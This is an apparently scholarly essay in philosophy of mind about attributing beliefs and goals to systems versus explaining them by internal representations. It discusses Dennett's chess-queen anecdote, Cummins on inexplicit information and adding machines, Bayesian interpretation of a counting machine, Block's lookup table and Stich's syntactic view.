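# Semantic characterisation and representation-based explanation of cognitive systems

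## Two ways of describing a system by content

People explain what other people do by saying what they believe and want, and they talk about animals and machines in much the same way. A player facing a chess computer may say that it wants to trade bishops or that it has not noticed a threat. Cognitive scientists, who study perception, memory and reasoning as information processing, also explain behaviour by representations, which are structures inside a system that stand for things and that the system's processes use. Both kinds of explanation describe a system by content, that is, by what it believes, wants or represents. The two descriptions often apply together. For example, a program described as knowing where its king stands usually keeps a record of the king's square. But one description can also apply without the other, as in a remark about computer chess that the American philosopher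 Daniel Dennett reported in the 1970s.

### The remark and where it comes from

The designer of a chess-playing program once criticised a rival program to Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." A queen brought out in the first few moves is an easy target for lesser pieces, and the designer added that one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. An opponent could therefore use the description to predict how the program would play. Yet Dennett wrote that the program had many levels of explicit representation, none of which contained anything roughly synonymous with "I should get my queen out early".

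The story first appeared in print in Dennett's *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought* (1977), a book review in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He reprinted the review as "A Cure for the Common Code?" in *Brainstorms* (1978, reissued 1981), a collection of his essays. According to his acknowledgements, a typescript was circulating during 1976, so the "recent conversation" he mentions probably took place by then.

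Jerry Fodor, the philosopher and psychologist whose book Dennett was reviewing, held that thinking is computation in an inner code, and that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to a formula of that code. Dennett took this to require that the formula actually occur in the believer's head. Just before the chess story, he considered hamsters whose decisions fit Bayesian decision theory, the mathematical account of how to choose under uncertainty. He "utterly" disbelieved that the hamsters' controls must therefore contain formulae of that theory. The chess program was his example of a system that people could usefully describe as having a belief although it contained no matching formula. He said that the designer's remark picks out features that emerge from the program's computational processes, and he saw no reason to expect talk of human beliefs to relate any more directly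 to psychological processes.

Dennett's story is thin evidence because he named neither the designer nor the program and printed none of the code. Later writers have had to fill in the details. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who did so most carefully, calls the story a parable.

### Content, states and tokens

*Content* is what a state, a sentence or a description says or is about, and English usually gives it in a "that" clause. In "the program believes that the white queen is on d1", the content is that the white queen is on d1. The encyclopedia article *Content, Mental* explains that the verb specifies the type of state, here belief, and the clause gives its content. A player can believe, hope or fear that the queen is on d1, and can believe any number of other things about the queen. On most accounts the content is a *proposition*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes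 as whatever sentences express. An English and a German commentator who report the same fact about a position express the same proposition in different sentences. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are made of, but the chess example doesn't depend on the answer.

An *intentional state* is a state, such as a belief or a desire, that one identifies by its content and its owner's attitude to that content. "Intentional" here has little to do with doing things on purpose. It comes from *intentionality*, a term of medieval origin that Franz Brentano revived in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) defines intentionality as the power of minds to be about, to represent, or to stand for things.

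The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likens beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. The belief that the queen is on d1 is false if the queen is elsewhere, whereas a desire that the queen be on h5 is unsatisfied until it gets there. The designer's phrase "It thinks it should" is worded as a belief, but the content of that belief is advice about what to do, and one could as well say that the program has the goal of moving its queen early. Cummins uses both wordings, and the difference matters little for his purposes.

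A *semantic characterisation* describes a system by propositional content, whether or not anything inside the system has that content. Cummins calls this an "intentional characterization". A semantic characterisation that ascribes an intentional state, as the designer's does, is an *attribution*. Someone can make an attribution after watching a few games, without looking inside the machine.

Saying that a system has representations, by contrast, makes a claim about what is inside it. A *representation* is a state or structure in a system that has content and that the system's processes use. A simple chess program might keep a table of sixty-four entries, one for each square, with a number in each entry for the piece that stands there. The table represents the position, and the routine that lists the legal moves reads it. A *token* is a particular physical occurrence of a representation, in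 one machine at one time. If two computers run the same program and have reached the same position, each holds its own token of the same table. In these terms, Dennett claims that no token in the rival program had the content that the queen should come out early, although the designer attributed that content to the program.

Tokens matter because they can help explain what a system does. A *representation-based explanation* cites the representations that the system builds, stores and operates on. Suppose a program moves its king out of check. The explanation might be that its table recorded an enemy bishop on the king's diagonal, that a routine for detecting checks read the table, and that the program then discarded every move that left the king under attack. Each step refers to a structure and to something that a process does with it, whereas "It thinks it should get its queen out early"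 refers to no structure.

### The program's text and the running system

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins 1986) begins by clarifying Dennett's talk of what one can find "in that program". "Program" may mean the text that a programmer writes or the system that exists while a machine is executing that text. The representations that matter are those the running system constructs as it runs and those in any database it holds at that time. Searching the text for a line about queens can miss these representations. It can also turn up things that the running system lacks, such as a programmer's comment on queen moves, which the machine ordinarily ignores.

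Cummins illustrates this with an imaginary system called CHESS. Whenever a certain circumstance C occurs, one of its rules has it construct the goal of deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating. The rule does not mention the queen. But suppose that, because of how CHESS usually opens, C regularly occurs early in the game, while the queen has the highest rating. Then in many games the running system will build a token with the content DEPLOY THE QUEEN, although no line of its program text has that content. Cummins thinks it is all too easy to write programs that do unintended things like this, and that the real program behind the anecdote was very likely one of them.

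If CHESS had a goal in memory with the content DEPLOY THE QUEEN, and that goal produced the early queen moves, then the designer's remark was true because it matched the goal's content. Cummins calls this case boring and sets it aside by stipulating that CHESS never constructs or uses any representation with that content. He says this is surely the case Dennett intended, and Dennett's argument against Fodor does need it. But the stipulation turns the example from a report about a 1970s program into a thought experiment, which can show that such a system is possible but cannot show how often programmers have built one.

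### Two readings of the remark

With the token gone, what sort of description is "It thinks it should get its queen out early"? Cummins offers two readings.

Dennett may have meant only that CHESS plays *as if* its program had set it the goal of bringing the queen out early. On this as-if reading, the description is a claim only about CHESS's moves, which is all an opponent needs in order to chase the queen. One can check it by looking at games, and it would apply equally to any two programs that brought the queen out in the same circumstances, however different they were inside.

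Cummins prefers the information reading, on which the system contains the information that the queen should come out early, in some sense that helps explain how it plays, but does not represent it. This is a stronger claim, since it could be false of a program whose games fit the description perfectly. Anyone who makes it has to say where the information is and how it affects the play. Cummins suggests several places to look, including the order in which the program considers its pieces and the replies that good opponents tend to make.

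Cummins uses the term *inexplicit information* for information that a system has although no token in it carries that content. He admits that "untokened" might be the better word, but it "just doesn't sound right". He also has qualms about "information". In the philosopher Fred Dretske's usage, a system can have the information that something is so only if it is so. Cummins sees merit in that rule but has to drop it to cover the chess case. Bringing the queen out early is usually bad advice, and describing the program's fault should not require that advice to be correct.

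Cummins assumes that Dennett meant the information reading, and adds in a note that Dennett perhaps does not distinguish it from the as-if reading, being an instrumentalist about goals (someone for whom talk of goals is a tool for prediction). Dennett's writing contains evidence for both readings. In the introduction to *Brainstorms*, Dennett proposes that what two believers that snow is white have in common is that one can predictively attribute that belief to each of them. If that is all there is to having a belief, the as-if reading leaves little out. But in the chess passage, Dennett writes that the designer's remark describes features of the program that emerge from its computational processes, which sounds like a claim about more than the program's moves. The information reading therefore has some support in the text, though I would not call it the obvious one.

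The same ambiguity appears in arguments about current AI systems. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reports the objection that the outputs of such systems cannot generally be taken to accurately reflect stable internal states that play the role of beliefs. This objection has force only if attributing a belief to a system is meant to describe its internal states. The paper also considers a critic who accepts that it is useful to talk as if these systems were agents but insists that they are really just mechanisms. It replies that anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously should treat this usefulness as good evidence that they are agents.

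### What fixes the content

The information reading makes it harder to justify attributing one content rather than another. When there is a token, one can point to it, see which processes use it and for what, and argue about what it stands for. CHESS, as Cummins has now set it up, has no such token, and more than one "that" clause may fit the games: for example, that the queen should come out early, that the strongest piece should, or that quiet knight moves are a waste of time. The designer picked one of these, and we still need to know whether it was the right one and what would make it right.

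Cummins asks what determines the content of a description at this level, and how that content relates to what the system explicitly represents. He agrees with Dennett that people commonly and usefully describe systems by contents that the systems nowhere represent. But he doubts Dennett's "intentional systems theory" because, in his view, we would go on doing so under this theory without worrying about how those contents relate to the ones the systems explicitly represent.

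This criticism is a little hard on Dennett, who raised a related problem in the same review that Cummins quotes. There he distinguishes the beliefs and desires attributed to a whole person from the *sub-personal* contents that a theorist assigns to events inside the person. He also distinguishes the content that a signal has for the part of the system that receives it from the content that an outside observer can give it. In his example, an observer who knows some optics can describe a receptor in the retina as signalling red light at a certain location. The next stage of the visual system does not use facts about wavelengths, and it receives at most a report that some unspecified quality is intense at that location. A chess program offers a similar case. If its table codes a queen as 9 and a rook as 5, the programmer reads the 9 as "queen", but a routine that merely sorts pieces by value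 treats it as a number larger than 5.

So even where a token exists, we must ask for whom, or for what, it has its content. Dennett answers that a thing represents something within a system because of its function there. This helps explain what tables and signals represent. It does not explain what makes "the queen should come out early" the right description of a whole program in which no table or signal has that function, and Cummins emphasises this part of the problem.

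CHESS is a case of attribution without a matching representation, but a system can also have a representation without a matching belief. A program that looks several moves ahead records each position it examines, including some in which it has already lost its queen, and nobody would conclude that it believes its queen is gone. Cummins's conditions for belief allow for this. He requires that a representation of the world be available as a premise in reasoning and that it can be assessed against evidence. A structure can have content and serve a function in a system without meeting either requirement.

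## How beliefs and goals are attributed from behaviour

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained how people attribute beliefs and goals to a chess computer by comparing this with two other ways of predicting its moves. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many physical variables for anyone to try it. In practice, people use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they notice that the machine isn't plugged in. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that each part does its job. If they have the program, they can follow its instructions to predict the next move, and they will be right unless the machine malfunctions.

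In 1971, Dennett already thought the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. Their opponents could still take the *intentional stance* by assuming that the machine would choose the most rational move, given its goals and its information about the position, and preparing for that move. This saves a lot of work but adds a risk, because the prediction fails if the program plays badly as well as if the machine breaks down.

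### The steps of the intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a procedure for attributing beliefs and goals to any system. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and in the same way what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further those desires, given those beliefs. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We credit it with beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and with desires to eat and stay alive, so we predict that it will go for the cheese.

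Dennett gives rules for what a system "ought" to believe and want. The observer should attribute to it all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Someone who has sat in a room for an hour will know where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers. The observer should also attribute desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and for whatever the system believes is a means to these. Since the rule for beliefs produces only truths, each false belief needs a separate explanation of how it arose, such as that a normally reliable friend said something untrue.

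Real systems are not perfectly rational, so the observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as evidence comes in. Dennett notes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our view of what the person knew or how much he cared about the outcome, and only later question his rationality. The remark about the program's queen must come from this kind of revision. Someone who assumed that the program played good chess would not predict early queen moves, so the designer must have seen it play or known something about how it worked.

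Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that behaviour can refute an attribution, because explaining away every failure by adding another belief soon becomes absurd. To maintain that a woman did not believe her gun was loaded, an observer might say that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. The observer must then explain how she came by that fantasy, and that explanation will need further explanations.

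### Why Dennett calls good attributions objectively true

One could use this procedure to predict behaviour without accepting that it uncovers any facts about beliefs. In 1971, Dennett claimed only that we can predict intentional systems by ascribing beliefs to them, not that they really have any. By 1981, he also claimed that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that it has whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. Observers may choose whether to take the stance, but Dennett holds that how well it would work is an objective fact.

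Dennett tested this claim against an objection from Robert Nozick. In Nozick's example, Martians can predict everything people do by calculating the motions of particles. They don't need the intentional stance, so it may seem that humans are believers only in the eyes of less capable observers. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians could predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone, but countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians did not see this, they would miss a real pattern.

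Dennett later gave "really there" a more exact meaning by borrowing the idea of compression from information theory. Take a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in which black and white bars alternate and a printing fault has flipped some of the dots. A *bit map* describes the picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clean, a shorter message is enough, such as "ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, with the following exceptions". As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the message is no shorter than the bit map. By Dennett's criterion, data contain a real pattern if they have some description shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds it.

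Dennett moves from dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off and all follow one rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Some enormous arrangements of cells work as general-purpose computers, so in principle one of them could play chess. An observer who knew only the rule would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the next move. An observer who recognised the chess player could instead predict it by working out White's best move. This second method is riskier, since the program may play poorly or stray cells may wreck it, but it saves an immense amount of calculation.

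On this view, an attribution can be objectively good without being the only good one. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Their predictions mostly agree but sometimes differ, even about whether she will take her own life. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise, and each does well over the long run. Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this leaves and proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the system instantiates the pattern well, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation.

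### Beliefs as probabilities

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a formula for what a simple machine ought to believe, which Dennett does not. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choice under uncertainty. An agent receives signals that depend on the hidden state of the world, and its actions earn rewards and may change that state. Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know how the machine works and ask whether we can consistently interpret its workings as updating beliefs and making decisions, whereas Dennett asked whether the intentional stance predicts a system well.

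At each step, the machine receives an input i and moves from its internal state m to a new state m′. Its output depends only on its current state. The interpreter adds a set of hidden states, a model of how they change and produce inputs, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. The interpreter also adds an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states. The value ψ(h | m) is the probability that the machine, when in state m, gives to the world being in state h.

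Such a reading has to meet two conditions. One is that the attributed beliefs change as Bayes's rule requires. When input i takes the machine from m to m′, the new belief must be

ψ(h′ | m′) = P(h′, i | m) / P(i | m)

Here P(h′, i | m) is the probability, given the attributed model and the beliefs at m, that the world moves to h′ and the machine receives i. P(i | m) is the probability that the machine receives i, whichever state the world moves to. The other condition is that in each state the machine outputs the action with the highest expected total reward given those beliefs, with later rewards counting for less.

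Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output switches when that number passes 0.1188. The attributed beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. The hidden states and rewards may exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never observes the rewards.

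### An illustration with a counter

Suppose a machine stores a single number n, which starts at 0. Signal A raises n by one and signal B lowers it by one. The machine bets on A whenever n is above 0, and on B otherwise. We interpret it as trying to find out which of two fixed states, A or B, the world is in. On this interpretation, it starts out giving each state a probability of one half and takes each signal to be right 80 per cent of the time.

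On this model, an A signal is four times as likely in state A as in state B, so Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on A by 4 after each A signal. Each B signal divides them by 4. The odds are therefore 4^n to 1, and the belief in A is 1/(1 + 4^−n), which is 0.80 at n = 1 and 0.94 at n = 2. Updating directly from 0.80 after another A signal gives the same result, 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If the machine's goal is to bet correctly, its bets are also optimal, because its belief in A exceeds one half exactly when n is above 0.

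Now suppose that the counter cannot go above 2. At n = 2, a further A signal leaves the machine in the same internal state, so the interpretation map must assign it the same belief, 0.94, whereas Bayes's rule gives 0.98. The Bayesian reading therefore fails, even though the capped machine makes the same bets as the original for many sequences of signals. Their bets differ after three A signals followed by two B signals, when the original is at 1 and bets on A, while the capped machine is at 0 and bets on B. Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact updating, so it excludes machines like this one that are only approximately Bayesian.

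The uncapped counter satisfies the definition in more than one way. If we say the machine takes its signals to be 90 per cent accurate, its belief in A becomes 1/(1 + 9^−n). Its updates still follow Bayes's rule and its bets are still optimal.

| n | Belief in A, signals 80% accurate | Belief in A, signals 90% accurate | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | B |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | A |
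| 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 | A |

The goal can vary too. Suppose a correct bet earns one unit, a wrong bet on A loses two and a wrong bet on B loses nothing. Betting on A is then better than betting on B only when the belief in A is above 0.75. Under the 80 per cent reading, the belief rises from 0.50 at n = 0 to 0.80 at n = 1, so the same bets are optimal for this more cautious goal.

Behaviour alone therefore does not determine what the machine believes or wants. Examining its internal mechanism would not help in this case, because the same counter supports all of these readings. Dennett could appeal to the machine's surroundings, since he tells observers to attribute the beliefs that a system ought to have given its place in the world. If the signals really are 80 per cent accurate, that is a reason to prefer the 80 per cent reading. Biehl and Virgo deliberately leave out the real environment because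 they want to allow for agents with a mistaken model of it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem in practical terms. Beliefs, desires and actions form a triad, and an observer unsure of both the beliefs and the desires has only the actions as evidence. The paper also suggests that some beliefs may have no exact content. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no settled belief about whether it is in the bedroom or a cupboard.

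### Attribution from behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system as a *stochastic process*, specified only by how likely each output is after any history of inputs and outputs, without reference to internal states. To attribute a mental state to the system, a theorist imagines an environment that sends it signals and responds to its actions, together with a success signal that the system cannot see. This combination, called a *teleo-environment*, covers both what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it is supposedly trying to achieve. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

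Every system meets this definition, because one can always imagine an environment in which success is equally likely whatever the system does, and then any behaviour is optimal. A stricter definition would require a teleo-environment in which the system's actual behaviour is the *only* optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that such a teleo-environment exists exactly when the behaviour is deterministic (involves no chance). For any deterministic system, one can imagine a world in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. Behaviour that involves chance can't be the only optimal behaviour, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal then so are they. McGregor and his co-authors call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It counts against the idea that agents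 behave in some special way that would let an observer tell them from everything else.

They also found that attributed beliefs need not change by Bayes's rule alone. Suppose a system has either just succeeded and entered environment X or just failed and entered environment Y, and cannot tell which. Succeeding from X would require a different action than succeeding from Y. Even if X is much more probable, the system should act as if it were in Y, because in X it has already achieved its goal. So a theorist who updates the attributed beliefs by Bayes's rule must also assume, at each step, that success has not yet occurred. They call this *value-laden filtering*, and it makes the beliefs attributed to a system depend partly on the goal attributed to it.

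McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework determines which attributions are consistent but not which are better. Dennett's compression criterion can help rank them. If we attribute to a system the belief that it must do exactly what it does, we have to specify its entire behaviour, just as a bit map specifies every dot. The description "It is trying to bet correctly, and it takes its signals to be 80 per cent accurate" is much shorter, and the bets follow from it. But the criterion can't distinguish between 80 and 90 per cent, since the two descriptions are equally short.

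### Thermostats and lookup tables

If predictability makes something a believer, there may be far too many believers. Dennett's example is the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett rejects this attribution because it adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

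Dennett grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but he adds that these beliefs have very little content. Connected to other equipment, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in its organisation makes its states about heat. If engineers gave it vision to detect people shivering, some geographical information and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition would reduce the range of other jobs it could do, until its states could hardly be interpreted as being about anything except the temperature of that room. Dennett concludes that people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is very large. He therefore accepts much of the charge that his view is too liberal, which will not satisfy critics who think that a thermostat has no beliefs at all.

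The philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour, a vast but finite number. Whenever its partner types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own and only reproduced its programmers' intelligence. If he is right, two systems can behave alike even though only one of them thinks.

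We could likewise replace the counter with a table that lists the correct bet for every sequence of up to twenty signals. The table would need about two million entries, but it would bet exactly as the counter does over those twenty signals, so any attribution based on behaviour alone must treat the two alike over that range. Biehl and Virgo's conditions do not distinguish them either. Each entry corresponds to one sequence of signals, so we can map it to the belief that the counter would have after that sequence. Many entries will share the same belief, which the definition allows, and all the updates will follow Bayes's rule.

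*True Believers* contains the material for a reply to Block, though it does not mention him. Dennett points out that as designers widen the range of behaviour they want from a system, its internal complexity tends to grow explosively. A table for a hundred signals would need more than 10^30 entries, while the counter would still store just one number. The brain is finite, compact and fast, and can keep learning new things almost without limit, so it must rely on a much more efficient principle. This is good reason to believe that no real system with flexible, wide-ranging behaviour works by lookup. But Block needed only the logical possibility of his machine, so the argument does not refute him. If being a believer is just being predictable from the intentional stance, his machine would be a believer for that hour. Dennett must either accept this or add a condition about how the behaviour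 is produced.

### What an attribution explains

Even without such a condition, an attribution can explain behaviour as well as predict it. Dennett gives the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York understand it, whereas changing its colour or typeface would make much less difference. The belief that the lunch is free explains why people come in, because that belief is what their coming in depends on. *Intentions and Representations* (Gallagher, 2024) discusses a similar view held by the philosopher Kathy Wilkes. She held that explaining why Flora flounced out of a party requires citing Flora's reasons, but doesn't require any commitment about the processes in Flora's brain.

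We can say that the intentional stance works on people because evolution has made them fairly rational, but Dennett accepted that this does not explain how the machinery behind their behaviour works. Fodor's inner code is one possible explanation. Dennett expected some loose version of it to prove correct, but he objected to treating it as obvious. The success of the intentional stance shows that there is a pattern in behaviour, but whether a matching pattern of structures in the brain produces it is a further empirical question. Natural selection, for instance, can lead creatures to follow a sensible rule without representing it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics.

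Attributing a belief to the betting machine does not specify its mechanism. "It thinks A is more likely" is equally apt whether the machine keeps one counter, compares separate tallies of A and B signals, or looks up its bets in a table. These mechanisms would differ in how much memory they need, how long they take to answer and how they go wrong when a part fails. McGregor and colleagues see a similar gap in their own framework, which cannot distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, since the two are true in exactly the same circumstances. Yet a person may take longer over the second and make more mistakes with it. McGregor and colleagues suspect that a theory would have to include the form in which a system holds its information, and how it processes that information, to explain those delays and mistakes.

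## How a computational explanation uses representations

Computational theories try to explain how people think, including how long they take and where they go wrong, by treating thinking as a series of operations on representations. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) argues that philosophers should pick one such theory and ask what representations contribute to its explanations. He advises against asking what mental representation is in general, because everyday psychology, symbol-processing programs and neuroscience may each use a different notion of it. He picks the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules, and develops his account from the example of an adding machine, because the usual explanation of how it adds already refers to both representation and computation.

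### How a machine adds

Addition relates numbers, but a machine contains only physical parts, so it cannot literally take two and three and produce five. In the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins explains that it adds by handling numerals, which stand for numbers. If someone presses "clear", "2", "plus", "3" and "equals", the display shows "5". Let g be the function that leads from each sequence of button presses to the display that follows it. The machine *satisfies* g, because its presses really do cause those displays. It *instantiates* addition if we can interpret the presses and displays as numbers in such a way that g turns out to be addition. This requires an interpretation I such that

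g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y)

Here x is a sequence of presses and y is a display. I(x) is the pair of numbers the presses stand for, and I(y) is the number the display stands for. In the example, I(x) is (2, 3) and I(y) is 5. Two plus three is five, so the condition holds, and it must also hold for the other sums the machine does.

Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the London bridge whose two towers are joined by an upper and a lower span. The lower span is the causal process from the presses to the display. The upper span is addition, which leads from the pair of numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation, which links the presses and the display to numbers. From the presses, we can go up the first tower to the pair (2, 3) and across the top to five, or across the bottom to the display "5" and up the second tower to five. The machine adds because both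 routes lead to the same number.

A system can satisfy a function without computing anything, as a set mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings. An adding machine computes a function by executing a program, a series of simpler steps in which the result of one step sets off the next. Cummins compares this to a recipe for hollandaise sauce, which breaks down a task the cook can't do directly into steps he can, such as adding three eggs to a bowl. But the eggs are not representations, since we can see what the cook is doing without taking them to stand for anything. For Cummins, the things a computation operates on are representations when we need to interpret them to see the computation as something else, such as addition.

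### Mislabelled buttons

Cummins argues that although "5" is our numeral for five, it might mean something else in the machine. If the factory accidentally swaps the caps of the 2 and 7 buttons, pressing the button marked 7, then "plus", then 3 gives "5". Pressing the button marked 2, then "plus", then the same button again gives "14". Both sums are wrong according to the labels, but if we interpret the button marked 7 as two and the button marked 2 as seven, these sums and all the others are right. We can call the buttons mislabelled only because they have a meaning in the machine that doesn't depend on their labels.

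Cummins concludes that instantiating addition is enough for the machine to represent numbers. He thinks it represents numbers because it adds, and that this is more important than the sense in which it adds because it represents numbers. An archaeologist who dug up an unfamiliar adding machine might know from documents what it was for and even be able to turn its handle, but she would not know how to use it until she found an interpretation on which its movements were sums.

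Cummins finds the same kind of representation in Galileo's diagrams of motion, where the areas of figures stand for distances. If a body speeds up steadily from rest to 10 metres per second over 4 seconds, it travels 20 metres, and a triangle with a base of 4 and a height of 10 has an area of 20. The area represents the distance because calculations with these areas give the right results for moving bodies. He calls this *s-representation*, with "s" for simulation. A state s-represents something if it plays the corresponding part in a system that simulates the thing's behaviour.

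Simulation can be better or worse, so s-representation comes in degrees. It also depends on the routines that use a symbol, as well as on the symbol itself. A programmer may label a data structure "Kclubs" and intend it to represent the king of clubs in a bridge-playing program. Cummins says that if the program is a complete failure, the structure does not represent that card. Fixing a mistake in the routines that use the structure may make it represent the card, even though the structure itself stays the same.

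### Why not every mapping counts

If any one-to-one mapping could serve as an interpretation, an adding machine would also be a multiplying machine, because we could interpret each display as the product of the numbers entered.

| Numbers entered | Display | Read as a sum | Read as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

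The display "4" must now mean four after the inputs 2 and 2 but three after 1 and 3. To know what it means, we have to ignore the display and multiply the numbers ourselves. Cummins calls this cheating, because we do the multiplication that the machine was supposed to do. Designing calculators that could multiply as well as add was an achievement, and this reading would make it trivial.

Requiring the two functions to have the same structure would rule out the multiplication reading, but it would still allow readings in which the interpreter does some of the computing. For example, we could interpret the buttons as usual but take each display to stand for 2π times its usual value. The machine would then seem to compute 2π(x + y), although it only adds and we multiply by 2π. Cummins wants a *direct* interpretation, in which the system does all the computing, but he admits that he does not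 know how to define directness.

Cummins considers two conditions: the interpretation should not contain the function that the machine is supposed to compute, and it should not ignore the display. The first is easy to get round because any real machine handles only finitely many sums, so someone could write out the interpretation on which it multiplies as a huge table and look up each answer without calculating. The second is also easy to get round, for example by adding a rule that "5" always means "no answer", which forces the user to look at the display. Cummins also cannot exclude every interpretation that takes effort, because a machine that works in base 3 still adds, even though many people find reading it as hard as adding.

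Cummins suggests that directness should depend on the complexity of the interpretation, not on how hard a particular person finds it. One way to develop this idea is Millhouse's test for patterns, which favours interpretations that a short program can compute. But a program for multiplication is also short, so the test would have to compare rival interpretations rather than just set a limit on program length. Cummins himself only assumes that the problem has a solution. He argues that the standard explanation of addition is correct and needs a non-trivial notion of interpretation, so there must be one. This assumption is reasonable for adding machines, because everyone agrees on what they do, but it is less reassuring for brains, because the right interpretation is in dispute.

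Even a good definition of directness would probably leave more than one acceptable reading. A shop that sells socks in pairs can read "2", "3" and "5" as numbers of pairs or as 4, 6 and 10 single socks. Cummins accepts that the same symbols can represent many different things. The machine's ability to simulate other functions does not undermine the explanation of how it adds. But he does want to exclude contrived readings, such as one on which "5" stands for Richard Nixon and a function made up to fit replaces addition. He says that "5" does not track anything that happens to Nixon, but again he has no general rule for excluding such functions.

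### From adding to reasoning

The computational theory extends this explanation to thought by replacing addition with inference. Cummins assumes that a system thinks about a subject, rather than merely responding to it, when its behaviour is reasonable given its inputs and internal states. Standards of reasoning apply only to things that can be true or false, so he describes a cognitive capacity as a function that leads from some propositions to others, as premises lead to a conclusion. These propositions form the upper span of the bridge, and operations on symbols form the lower span.

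Suppose a program contains the symbols "P" and "if P then Q", and a routine responds to their shapes by writing "Q". If we interpret "P" as "it is raining" and "Q" as "I need to drive to work", the program has drawn a valid conclusion. Cummins holds that this is the same kind of representation as in a calculator, which represents numbers without having beliefs.

The explanation requires that we can specify the upper span without first looking at how a particular system works. Arithmetic defines addition, but nothing comparable defines recognising a face or dressing suitably for an occasion. Cummins calls this the *specification problem*. In mechanics, Galileo could try to simulate natural laws, but there are no special laws of clothing. Cummins doubts that anyone could compile the rules about washing, ironing and dressing for occasions into a program with human judgement about clothes. Experts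 in such matters may rely on examples rather than rules, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued. If nobody can specify the function, we can only define thinking as whatever people do when they solve problems, find their way home and so on.

In 1989, Cummins thought that without such specifications the theory could progress only by trial and error. Engineers have since trained neural networks to recognise faces from examples, without writing down a rule for doing so. People can therefore sometimes build a system with a capacity they have not specified. But such a system is still hard to explain in Cummins's way, because there is no independently stated function to map its internal steps onto.

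### Stich's challenge

Even when symbols can be interpreted, the interpretation may seem to add nothing to the explanation. The routine that writes "Q" responds only to the shapes of the symbols. It would do the same if "P" meant that the queen was under attack and "Q" that she should move. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that psychologists should therefore classify mental states by their *syntax* (the formal properties that determine how a system processes them) and not mention their content.

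Ramsey (2007), in *Representation in classical computational theories*, reports Stich's example of Mary, who runs out of a burning building. We would normally say that she believed there was a fire and wanted to escape. On Stich's account, inhaling smoke produces a state with a certain syntactic form. Together with a stored conditional, this state causes another, and so on until Mary leaves the building. This explains her movements without referring to what any of the states mean. Stich also thought that attributions of content were too vague for science and failed for people very unlike us, such as young children.

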